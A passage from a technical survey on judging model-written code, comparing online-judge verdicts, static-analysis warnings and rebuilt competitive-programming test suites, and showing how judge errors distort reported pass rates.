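| Runtime error | 12 | Four integer overflows, four buffer overflows and four other memory faults |
| Wrong answer | 7 | – |
| Compile error | 4 | All had the wrong number of parameters |
| Time limit exceeded | 2 | – |

The paper's text gives wrong answers and timeouts as 39.6% of the rejections, but they account for nine of the 25, which is 36%. Chong and colleagues could have prevented the compile errors by including LeetCode's function declaration in the prompt.

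Runtime errors were the largest group partly because LeetCode compiles the code with AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses while a program runs. Suppose a program looks for the largest number in a list but reads one element too many. Without the tool, it would read whatever was stored after the list, and its answer would still be right if that value was no larger than the largest number in the list. With the tool, LeetCode stops the program and returns "runtime error". Its verdict can therefore expose memory faults that comparing outputs would miss.

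Clang's analyser missed 8 of the 12 runtime errors. Some of these errors depend on the input data, which the analyser does not have. For example, whether a sum overflows depends on the numbers in the list.

Chong and colleagues also compared Clang's warnings for the model's code with those for the human code. Each set had 220 files, made up of the LeetCode solutions and 18 implementations of standard data structures, algorithms and cryptographic functions.

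| Clang's warning | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked size in a request for memory ("malloc overflow") | 81 | 61 |
| Array index out of bounds | 16 | 17 |
| Memory never freed | 8 | 16 |
| Use of a null pointer | 6 | 8 |
| Other | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 128 | 116 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4o's code is less secure than human code, but the whole difference comes from warnings about malloc overflows. Without those warnings, GPT-4o's code had 47 and the human code had 55.

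### Warnings about inputs that the constraints exclude

Many malloc overflow warnings concern sizes that cannot occur on LeetCode, such as a list with a negative length. Chong and colleagues checked the warnings by hand and found very few false ones. That is reasonable if a warning counts as true whenever the function would misbehave given such a size, but a true warning of this kind can have no bearing on whether the function solves the problem.

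The warnings about unfreed memory are similar. Some LeetCode problems state that the calling code will free the memory, so solutions to those problems are not supposed to free it. The human solutions had twice as many of these warnings as GPT-4o's.

Both kinds matter once someone reuses the code elsewhere. If a programmer copied the sum function into a web service that takes the length of the list from the user's request, anyone could crash the service by sending −1. Even if every user sent a valid length, the service would leak up to 800 kilobytes of memory per request, or up to 8 gigabytes after 10,000 requests.

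GPT-4o sometimes left out checks that a human programmer had included. In one graph implementation, the human version stopped if the number of vertices was negative or if memory allocation failed, but the model's version checked for neither.

Chong and colleagues also tested 15 data structures and algorithms by fuzzing, or running each program on many automatically altered inputs, including invalid ones. Three of the human programs had a bug that made fuzzing impossible. On the other 12, GPT-4o's code had 334 distinct crashes and 11 hangs, while the human code had 364 crashes and 6 hangs. The reported crash totals are 451 for GPT-4o and 364 for the human code, but the human total covers only those 12 programs. These results do not support a general claim that the model's code was more fragile.

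A warning about memory can also reveal a fault that affects valid inputs. LeetCode's problem 523 asks whether a list contains two or more consecutive numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. GPT-4o's program used a table indexed by the remainder after division by k, but gave it only as many entries as the list had numbers. For the list [23, 2] and k = 6, the first remainder is 5 but the table has only two entries, so the program reads outside it. Clang gave no warning, but LeetCode returned "runtime error".

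The model's second attempt gave the table k entries, which fixed the indexing. This time Clang warned about the unchecked size. LeetCode then ran the program with k = 1,000,000,000, for which the table would need 4 gigabytes, and the program exceeded the memory limit. Clang had flagged the right line, but checking the size would not have solved the problem, because the program needed to store only the remainders that occurred.

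The second attempt came from an experiment on 60 of the LeetCode programs, half of which had warnings. Chong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite the programs without a particular kind of fault. Among the programs that had warnings, malloc overflows fell from 40 to 24, but out-of-bounds warnings rose from 15 to 18. Four malloc overflows appeared in programs that previously had no warnings, including the one for problem 523.

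### Style problems in accepted programs

Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, compared verdicts and warnings on a much larger set of programs. They asked the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to solve 2,033 LeetCode problems in both Java and Python, which gave 4,066 programs. Of these, 2,756 passed LeetCode's tests, 1,082 gave wrong output, 177 had compile or runtime errors, and 51 were too slow.

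The researchers then ran Pylint and Flake8 on the Python programs and PMD and Checkstyle on the Java ones. They ignored messages about whitespace, line breaks and naming. The tools still found problems of style or maintainability in 1,930 programs:

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Style or maintainability issues | 1,243 | 687 |
| No such issues | 1,513 | 623 |

45% of the passing programs had issues, compared with 52% of the failing ones. Of the programs without issues, 71% passed, compared with 64% of those with issues. A clean report is therefore only slight evidence that a program is correct. Problem difficulty may explain even this small difference, since harder problems led to more failures and more issues. Among the Java programs, the share without issues fell from 54% on easy problems to 33% on hard ones.

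Most of the common issues have no effect on a program's output. In Java, the most frequent was declaring several variables in one statement, which occurred in 334 programs. In Python, it was looping over positions when the language has a neater form, which occurred in 213. The tools also detected mostly different issues. Among the ten most common issues in Python, unused variables were the only one that both Pylint and Flake8 detected. Among the ten in Java, PMD and Checkstyle had none in common. A figure such as 45% therefore depends heavily on the tools and rules that researchers choose.

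One warning concerned a parameter that ChatGPT's program didn't need. LeetCode's problem 1297 is to find how often the most frequent substring occurs, counting only substrings that are between a minimum and a maximum length and have no more than a given number of different letters. ChatGPT's program examined only substrings of the minimum length, and the analyser reported that it never used the maximum, which is a parameter only because LeetCode's template includes it. The maximum doesn't affect the answer, because any longer substring contains one of the minimum length that occurs at least as often and has no more different letters.

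Other programs contained mistakes in legal code. In problem 746, each stair has a cost, and the program must find the lowest total cost of reaching the top by climbing one or two stairs at a time. ChatGPT's program added the cost of the previous stair instead of the current one. For costs of 10, 15 and 20, it returned 25, but the right answer is 15. Comparing the output with the expected answer exposes the mistake, but a style checker has no basis for flagging it, because adding either stair's cost is legal code.

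Static analysis warnings can be more useful than verdicts for repairing style, because they often identify the line and suggest a change. With these details, ChatGPT fixed more than 60% of the style and maintainability issues in its Python code. For wrong answers, a general request for better code worked better in a single round than giving ChatGPT the failing test. But over several rounds, detailed feedback produced more programs with no problems of any kind.

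Attempts to improve style can also break a program. For LeetCode's *Maximum 69 Number*, Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues first told ChatGPT only that its code had quality issues. ChatGPT replaced the whole method with one that failed the tests. When they gave it PMD's message about a loop, it rewrote that loop and the program remained correct. Researchers who use warnings to improve code therefore need to rerun the tests.

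### Whether pass rates and quality rise together

Later studies found no consistent relationship between how often a model's programs pass tests and how clean its code is. Most of these studies examined the same question using a benchmark's own tests instead of submitting programs to a judge.

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks. The authors work for Sonar, which sells the analyser they used, SonarQube, and so has an interest in showing that tests are not enough. They report no direct correlation between pass rate and quality. Their main measure was the number of issues per passing task, but this counted issues in every program, including those that failed and those that had no tests. The totals in the paper allow a simpler comparison:

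| Model | Tests passed | Lines per program | Issues per program | Issues per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 1.63 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 1.48 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.23 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.16 | 26.2 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 0.88 | 32.4 |

Models with higher pass rates had more issues per program but fewer per line, because they wrote longer programs. The quality ranking by issues per line is therefore the exact reverse of the ranking by issues per program. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the table shows that a claim about "quality" means little unless the measure is given.

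Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, used SonarQube to compare human and GPT-4o Python solutions to contest problems from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. A version of GPT-4o they fine-tuned on 240 of the problems wrote the cleanest code but had the lowest pass@1, at 0.47. The human programs all passed, but SonarQube reported the most "bugs" in them. In SonarQube, a bug is a pattern that may cause a failure, so a program can have one and still pass every test.

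The pass rates in that study are weak evidence, because the researchers tested only 15 programs from each group and used the examples in the problem descriptions as tests. The specially trained model solved seven and the ordinary one solved eight. GPT-4o solved 13 when its prompts included sample solutions, but these appear to have been human solutions to the same problem it had to solve.

Code that static analysis rates highly can also fail badly when run. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked three models, three times each, to build a Python program that reconstructs a family tree of species from their DNA. SonarQube gave all nine programs its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability. Only two ran without repairs, and none passed all seven tests even after the researchers fixed simple errors. One passed no tests. Unclear instructions may explain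 some of the failures, since every program failed the same two tests, but they do not explain why most programs needed repairs before they ran.

Changing the language of the prompt can raise or lower correctness and the number of static analysis warnings. Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, gave three models 460 programming tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Chinese prompts raised the Python pass rate for all three models, for example from 23% to 30% for GPT-4o mini. Flake8 warnings also increased, mostly because of formatting.

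The share of Claude 3.5's Java programs that passed fell from 37% with English prompts to 18% with Hindi prompts, yet the analyser reported fewer maintainability problems in the Hindi set. But it could examine only programs that compiled, 49% of the English set and 34% of the Hindi set, so the comparison left out many of the worst programs. On a second benchmark, where the models had to write methods for whole Python classes, the prompt's language made almost no difference to the warnings.

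The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2025, so the results do not show how clean the code from the strongest 2026 models is. They do show that researchers cannot infer code quality from a pass rate and have to measure it separately.

### Security and maintenance

Sabra and colleagues found between 67 and 141 security vulnerabilities in each model's 4,442 programs. Some programs had passwords written into the code, where anyone who can read it can find them. Others allowed path traversal, in which a user reaches private files by supplying a file name that leads out of the intended folder. A program with either flaw can return the right output on every ordinary test.

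By contrast, Santa Molison and colleagues found no vulnerabilities in any of their programs, whether people or models had written them. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A typical contest program reads some numbers and prints an answer, so it has no passwords to protect and no files to open. Running a security analyser on LeetCode solutions would therefore reveal little about how safely a model writes a web service. To test that, researchers need tasks in which the model could introduce vulnerabilities.

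Judges also fail to detect faults that matter only in long-running programs. SonarQube puts failing to close a file or network connection in its most serious category of bug. Claude Sonnet 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had about 58 bugs in this category, compared with 25. At least 50 of Claude Sonnet 4's were unclosed files or connections. On a judge, such a mistake usually does no harm because the operating system closes everything when the program ends, but a server that runs for months may eventually be unable to open any more files.

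Maintainability is harder to measure than security, because the usual metrics can disagree. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a program plus one. GPT-4o's LeetCode solutions in C averaged 7.4, and the human ones 8.1. But the model's solutions were also shorter, so when Chong and colleagues divided complexity by the number of lines, they concluded that the model's code was more complex. Spreading the same decisions over more lines would lower this measure. Making code more secure can also raise its complexity, because every check for bad input adds a decision.

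A verdict and an analyser's report can therefore agree or disagree about a program, as these four examples show:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | ChatGPT's *Maximum 69 Number*, after it rewrote the loop that PMD had reported | A ChatGPT program that correctly finds the distance to the nearest copy of a number, but also stores its position and never uses it |
| **Rejected** | GPT-4o's first program for problem 523, which reads outside a table that is too short | GPT-4o's second program for problem 523, which requests a table with a billion entries |

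## Judge verdicts compared with rebuilt test suites

Most published scores for code-writing models come from rebuilt test suites rather than online judges. A rebuilt test suite is a set of tests collected or generated to imitate the judge's official ones, and researchers usually run it on their own machines. LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, for example, both supply tests for LeetCode problems, although LeetCode keeps its own hidden. A suite can be weaker than the judge it imitates, but it can also catch faults that the judge misses.

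### Why and how researchers rebuild the tests

Automated submission is slow, and it takes up servers that people use. *CodeHacker* calls it impermissible to test AI agents on public judges, because a flood of submissions could degrade the service. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for programs that pass, needs even more verdicts than evaluation does. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) rules out the judge's verdicts as rewards because they take far too long to obtain. For a sense of scale, checking the tests in *CodeContests+* took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

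Researchers can rarely copy the official tests either. Codeforces shows tests after a contest, but Li and colleagues note that it cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. For the sum problem, 400 characters hold about 36 ten-digit numbers. The tests that researchers can copy in full are therefore the least likely to catch a slow program.

Rebuilding a suite for the sum problem would usually take five steps:

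1. Collect the examples in the problem statement and any official tests that the platform shows in full.
2. Generate more inputs, for instance with a program that prints a random list of a chosen length.
3. Run a validator on them and discard any that break the constraints.
4. Run several accepted programs on each remaining input and store the answer they agree on.
5. Run other programs whose official verdicts are known, and compare the results.

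The accepted programs in the fourth step replace the reference solution, which the platform may not publish. If they share a mistake, the suite will contain wrong answers.

### Measuring a suite against the judge

The comparison in the last step measures the share of correct programs that the suite accepts and the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Papers often call these the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Neither is enough alone, since a suite that rejected everything would have a true negative rate of 100% but a true positive rate of 0%.

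Here "correct" only means that the platform accepted the program, so errors in the official tests affect both measures. Suppose the official tests for the sum problem contain no list of negative numbers, but the rebuilt suite does. The judge accepts the program that starts at zero. The rebuilt suite correctly rejects it, but the comparison counts this as a false rejection. If 4% of accepted programs are wrong, as the random sample from UOJ suggests, a perfect suite would accept only 96% of the programs labeled correct. A result slightly below 100% can therefore mean that a suite is either worse or better than the judge, and finding out which requires checking individual programs.

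He et al. report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. With the same tests, precision is lower for a weak model than for a strong one, because the weak model writes more incorrect programs.

### CodeContests and its slow programs

For CodeContests, released with AlphaCode in 2022, Li and colleagues made new tests by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or replacing characters in existing test inputs. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. The new tests raised the average number per problem from 12.4 to 203.7. They also removed evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and those whose tests all had the same answer, since a program could pass those by always printing one answer, such as "YES".

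To see how much this helped, they checked by hand one passing program for each of 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had "solved". They did the same for two older benchmarks, HumanEval (short Python tasks) and APPS (a large collection of problems with tests taken from the web).

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
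| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests before the changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 4% is two of the 50 solved problems. It is not the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which could be far smaller. The model had a million attempts at each problem, so even a very rare false acceptance could make a problem look solved. The 4% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 50 programs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%.

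Slow programs remained a much bigger problem, with 21 of the 50 giving right answers but running too slowly. He and colleagues put this share at 46%, but that figure includes the 4% that were wrong. Li and colleagues' method of generating tests partly explains the problem. Raising a number can turn the list 3, 9, 4 into 3, 10, 4, but it cannot produce a list of 200,000 numbers, so the program that tries every pair would pass any number of such small tests.

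An input can also be invalid even when all 30 solutions agree on its output. For example, changing 2,000,000,000 to 2,000,000,001 takes the number outside the permitted range, but all 30 programs may still print the same sum. CodeContests+ ran validators on the 1.18 million generated tests, and only 67.1% passed.

### Benchmarks that use official tests

LiveCodeBench is best known for dating its problems so that researchers can look for contamination. In the version that Jain and colleagues describe, it has 511 problems with an average of 17 tests each. The tests come from different places:

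| Platform | Problems | Tests per problem | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | 267 | 15.6 | AtCoder's own public and hidden tests |
| LeetCode | 235 | 19.0 | Mostly generators written by GPT-4 Turbo |

The other nine problems are from Codeforces. For some recent LeetCode problems, Jain and colleagues added inputs that LeetCode had disclosed when real programs failed on them. These inputs are valuable because they are known to expose errors.

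A single LiveCodeBench score therefore combines two standards. A pass on an AtCoder problem means the program passed the platform's own tests, though on a different machine, while a pass on a LeetCode problem means it passed about 19 tests, most of them produced by generators that a language model wrote. If a model does better on the LeetCode problems, weaker tests could be part of the reason, so it helps to report each platform's score separately.

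*OJBench* uses the organisers' tests for all of its 232 problems, which come from the ICPC and China's National Olympiad in Informatics. The researchers ran contestants' correct submissions on these tests and dropped any problem where such a submission failed. The remaining problems have an average of 32 tests, with 17 for the olympiad and 64 for the ICPC. Every model's score fell as tests were added, which shows how much a benchmark overstates scores by running only some of the organisers' tests.

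The number of tests is a poor guide to their strength. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 64 programs for each problem, ran them all on the same inputs, and chose the program that most often gave the most common output. On USACO problems, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than 64 random inputs.

### Tests designed around likely mistakes

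HardTests, the dataset that He and colleagues built, has 26,600 problems from 13 judges. Instead of altering old inputs, they asked GPT-4o to produce several kinds of new ones, mostly by writing generator programs:

| Kind of input | How they made it | Example for the sum problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small | GPT-4o writes ten inputs directly | 5, −1, 7 |
| Random | A generator runs 20 times | 150,000 random numbers |
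| Hacks | GPT-4o describes faulty programs, then writes generators for inputs that would break them | A list with only negative numbers |

If a problem had only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", they replaced the random generator with a separate one for each answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether any two elements in a list add up to a given total. Short random lists would almost always give "no", so a program that always printed "no" could pass.

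GPT-4o also wrote a validator for each problem and a checker for the 25.4% of problems that needed one. To get the expected outputs, the researchers ran up to eight accepted programs and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Using GPT-4o cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

They then compared the suite's verdicts with official ones. They submitted model-written programs to Codeforces and ran other such programs on official AtCoder tests that had previously been public. The model-written programs covered 1,253 problems, with ten programs per problem from each model. For human programs, they used existing submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The table gives precision first, then the share of correct programs accepted. TACO is an older dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly.

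| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model | 61% / 79% | 52% / 86% | 79% / 92% |
| GPT-4o | 88% / 75% | 85% / 89% | 93% / 96% |
| People | 81% / 81% | 78% / 86% | 79% / 93% |

HardTests was the most precise suite for programs written by models, but TACO was slightly more precise for programs written by people. The HardTests paper attributes this difference to slow programs, which large tests can catch and which made up 30% of the models' failures but only 15% of the human ones.

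HardTests is also less reliable on hard problems than its averages suggest. On the hardest group, only 56% of the small model's programs that passed HardTests were correct, though this was still far better than 18% for TACO and 11% for CodeContests. The small model rarely solves such problems, so even a few wrongly accepted programs make up a large share of those that pass.

For this model, precision was 42% with only the small inputs. Adding the random and answer-specific inputs raised it to 65%, and adding the hacks raised it to 79%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell by less than one percentage point. For GPT-4o's programs, the hacks added only two points to precision.

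Inputs that expose slow programs are hard for models to write. In the TestCase-Eval benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's tests exposed 42% of programs that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that exceeded the time limit. All 15 models they list did worse on slow programs than on incorrect ones.

CodeContests+, also from 2025, replaces the tests in CodeContests. One model writes a generator and about 20 commands that set the size and type of input it produces. Another writes a validator. If the validator rejects an input, the first model gets the error message and revises its generator. Each validator must also accept the examples in the problem statement. This can catch a validator that is too strict, but not one that omits a constraint. Another model writes the checkers.

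The researchers compared the old CodeContests tests with the new ones on 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. The new suite accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on nearly twice as many problems as the old suite. Even its smallest version, with 25 tests per problem against about 100 in the old suite, met both thresholds on over 80% more problems.

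### Why evaluations of the same suite disagree

Two other papers compared these suites with official verdicts and got very different results. *AutoCode* used 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions to each, half of them correct. *CodeHacker* used only C++ programs and removed invalid tests before the comparison. The table gives *CodeHacker*'s results for 1,000 problems where comparing outputs is enough to judge a submission.

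| Suite | Correct programs accepted, *AutoCode* | Wrong programs rejected, *AutoCode* | Correct programs accepted, *CodeHacker* | Wrong programs rejected, *CodeHacker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 96.5% | 83.7% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

Invalid test inputs explain part of the difference. They make a test suite reject more wrong programs, but also more correct ones. CodeContests looks strict in the *AutoCode* results partly because it rejects so many programs of both kinds. *CodeHacker* reports that removing invalid tests from CodeContests+ with a better validator slightly lowered the share of wrong programs rejected, because some of those programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

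This is probably not the whole explanation. *CodeHacker* counted 99.7% of the tests in CodeContests+ as valid, yet the two papers' figures for the share of correct programs it accepts differ by almost 28 points. He et al. found that HardTests accepted 93% of correct human programs, also well above *AutoCode*'s figure of 74%. *CodeHacker* copied Codeforces's compiler setup. A slower machine, a different compiler or a missing checker can make the same tests reject many more programs. A suite's accuracy therefore depends on both the tests and the settings used to run them.

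*AutoCode* also presents its own test suite, which accepted 85.9% of correct programs and rejected 96.3% of wrong ones. To get a good validator, the researchers have a model write 10 valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a constraint. The model then writes three validators, and the researchers keep the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. They choose checkers in a similar way.

On 720 recent Codeforces problems, including interactive ones, *AutoCode*'s test suite matched the official verdict on 98.7% of model-written programs. A quarter of those programs were correct, so a suite that rejected everything would have matched on 75%. The suite accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. Because wrong programs outnumbered correct ones three to one, about 4% of the programs it accepted were wrong.

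### What better tests do for training

A model trained on false acceptances gets rewards for wrong programs. He and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems. They did this once with tests from TACO and once with tests from HardTests, then tried the resulting models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
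|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The difference in pass@10 is eight problems. Pass@1 improved over the original model by less than one point, or about one problem, which is too small to mean much.

Fine-tuning the model on its own solutions, one for each of 4,989 problems, raised pass@10 to 60.0% when the solutions had passed HardTests and lowered it to 54.9% when they had failed. Pass@1 fell in both cases, but less with the passing solutions.

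*CodeContests+* reports a similar experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on the new tests instead of the old ones raised its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium problems and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These modest gains are in the same direction as the results for HardTests.

### Adding hacks to a suite

General tests can still miss the fault in a particular program. *CodeHacker* starts from about 6,000 cases in which CodeContests+ accepted a program that the platform had rejected. An AI agent reads each program, tries out ideas by running code, and writes a generator for an input that should break it. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded on 65% of the programs, but on only 24% when it could not reason at length.

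Adding the successful hacks to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs it rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on the problems in the table above, and hardly changed the share of correct programs it accepted. The agent had designed these hacks to break programs from the same dataset, so the increase probably overstates how well they would catch new mistakes.

Programs that models wrote separately give a better idea of the effect:

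| Model | Pass@1 before the hacks | Pass@1 after | Accepted programs that the hacks broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

The last column shows the fall in each score as a share of the original score. This share is larger for weaker models, as expected when more of the submitted programs are wrong. Weak tests therefore inflate weaker models' scores proportionally more. The paper also notes that GPT-5 Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, so they are practically tied.

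The paper argues that some of the programs the platform accepted but the paper's test suite rejects contain real faults. That is possible, but the percentages alone cannot establish it.

### Answers from proved programs

Most suites take their expected answers from accepted programs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical proof that each program meets a formal specification. The team wrote a specification and a Rust program for each of 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. LeetCode or Codeforces accepted every program, and a tool called Verus checked the proofs.

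A specification has a precondition, which constrains the input, and a postcondition, which defines a correct result. For the sum problem, the precondition would require between 2 and 200,000 integers, each within the permitted range. The postcondition would require that no pair has a larger sum than the result and that some pair has exactly that sum.

Xie and colleagues also had a model write input generators and required a proof that every input a generator can produce meets the precondition. The proof serves the same purpose as a validator but covers all of the generator's possible outputs at once. The suite averages 246 tests per problem.

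However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the postcondition for the sum problem left out its second half, a program that always returned 4,000,000,000 would satisfy it, because no pair can have a larger sum. To find such gaps, Xie and colleagues paired valid inputs with wrong outputs and checked whether the postcondition rejected them. For the list 3, 9, 4, the incomplete postcondition would wrongly accept an output of 14.

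They found 60 incomplete postconditions this way. One was for a LeetCode problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if it is absent. The postcondition had allowed −9 and −8 as an answer.

Proved answers protect against a mistake that many programmers share, such as the false shortcut in the NERC problem about two arrays, unless the specification contains it too. Whether the tests catch a particular fault still depends on their inputs. The method also limits the choice of problems. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need decimal arithmetic or certain data structures, and dropped any whose proof neither an AI agent nor an expert could complete within set time limits.

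Tests would matter less if models could prove their own programs correct. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but produced a matching specification, program and proof for only 6.8%.

### A wrong program that passed a benchmark

Ma and colleagues trained a model to compare two programs for the same problem and find a valid input on which their outputs differ. The model found such an input for two programs that a benchmark had marked as correct.

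The problem gives a list of numbers. A move removes two neighbouring numbers and scores the difference between them, and the gap then closes. Moves continue until at most one number remains, and the task is to find the highest possible total. The model's input was this list of seven numbers:

98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96

One number must stay. It separates the numbers before it from those after it, so each side has to pair off completely. This is possible only if an even number of elements comes before it, so it must be in position 1, 3, 5 or 7.

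The best score for each side is the sum of its larger half minus the sum of its smaller half. This score is always achievable because some number from the larger half must stand next to one from the smaller half. Removing those two leaves a shorter list, where the same is true.

| Number that stays | Best score before it | Best score after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 (position 1) | 0 | 157 | 157 |
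| 2 (position 3) | 21 | 78 | 99 |
| 25 (position 5) | 105 | 17 | 122 |
| 96 (position 7) | 159 | 0 | 159 |

The right answer is 159. One way to reach it is to remove 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, and finally 2 and 79, which score 21, 61 and 77.

The other program printed 167. It also tried leaving the 86 in position 4, with three numbers on each side. From 98, 77 and 2, it left the middle value, 77, and counted 98 − 2 = 96. From 25, 79 and 96, it left 79 and counted 96 − 25 = 71. These add up to 167, but the moves are impossible because 98 and 2 cannot be neighbours while 77 is between them.

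The program would be correct if it tried only the odd positions. Its mistake never affects lists of even length, which it handles separately. The mistake also doesn't change the result for lists of three or five numbers, because leaving one of the end numbers always scores at least as much as the impossible moves. The program would therefore pass even a suite containing every possible list of up to six numbers.

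The example shows a gap in the benchmark's tests, though the problem's official tests may not have the same gap. Finding the input did not require a reference solution, because the two programs' different outputs proved that at least one was wrong. The calculation above shows which one.

### When a rebuilt suite is weaker or stronger

If a rebuilt suite accepts a program that the judge rejects, the program has usually failed a test that the suite lacks. This is most likely when researchers have only small or random inputs, or when the program is too slow. In the other cases, the judge is wrong, for instance because its reference solution contains a mistake.

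If a rebuilt test suite rejects a program that the judge accepts, the rejection is correct as long as the failing input is valid, the expected answer is correct and the program didn't fail only because the machine was slower. A suite that includes confirmed hacks missing from the official tests can therefore be stronger than the judge on those problems.

Agreement with the judge cannot show this kind of strength, because a suite that reproduced every official verdict, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. Ma and colleagues provide more direct evidence by using test inputs generated by their trained model to choose among programs by voting. These inputs led to better choices than the official ones on USACO problems, but the official inputs were slightly better on LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

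Where a platform allows it, researchers can run every program on the rebuilt suite and submit to the judge only those that pass, which greatly reduces the number of submissions. Any program that the judge then rejects points to a gap in the suite, and the failing input, if the platform discloses it, can become a new test.

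## What an acceptance rate says about a model

Judging errors do not affect all models equally. Suppose a share p of a model's programs is correct, the judge accepts correct programs with probability s, and it accepts wrong ones with probability f. The share of programs it accepts is then

a = p × s + (1 − p) × f

The first term counts the correct programs that pass, and the second counts the false acceptances. A researcher who knows s and f can work backwards from the acceptance rate to the true share:

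p = (a − f) / (s − f)

### Correcting a score

The table uses s = 0.98 and f = 0.10, which are in the range that rebuilt test suites reach.

| Correct programs | Accepted programs | Rejected programs that are in fact correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36.4% | 1% |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | 10% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 30% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 69% |

These errors make the acceptance rate too high for a model that gets fewer than 83.3% of its programs right and too low for one that gets more right. They also multiply every difference between models by s − f, or 0.88, so the 65-point gap between a model at 30% and one at 95% shrinks to 57.2 points. The ranking stays the same if s and f are the same for every model.

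False rejections matter more as models improve, because a strong model writes few wrong programs for the judge to accept by mistake but many correct ones for it to reject. Here the judge rejects 2% of correct programs, so no model can be expected to score above 98%. If 99% of a model's programs are correct, more than two thirds of the judge's rejections are mistakes.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own tests. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the model was blamed first. The imbalance may partly reflect where the researchers looked, since people tend to investigate a surprising failure, while a false acceptance looks like a success.

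*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction when one language model grades another's answers.

Researchers have to estimate s and f from a sample of programs whose correctness they have checked. Dividing by s − f magnifies any error. If s − f is 0.88, an error of one point in the acceptance rate becomes 1.1 points in the corrected score, but if s − f is 0.2, it becomes five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can then grow sharply. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with a range of uncertainty from −14.6 to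 +19.7, which was too wide to show which condition was better.

Another difficulty is that f depends on the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using its original tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests missed more of the stronger models' mistakes, accepting 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

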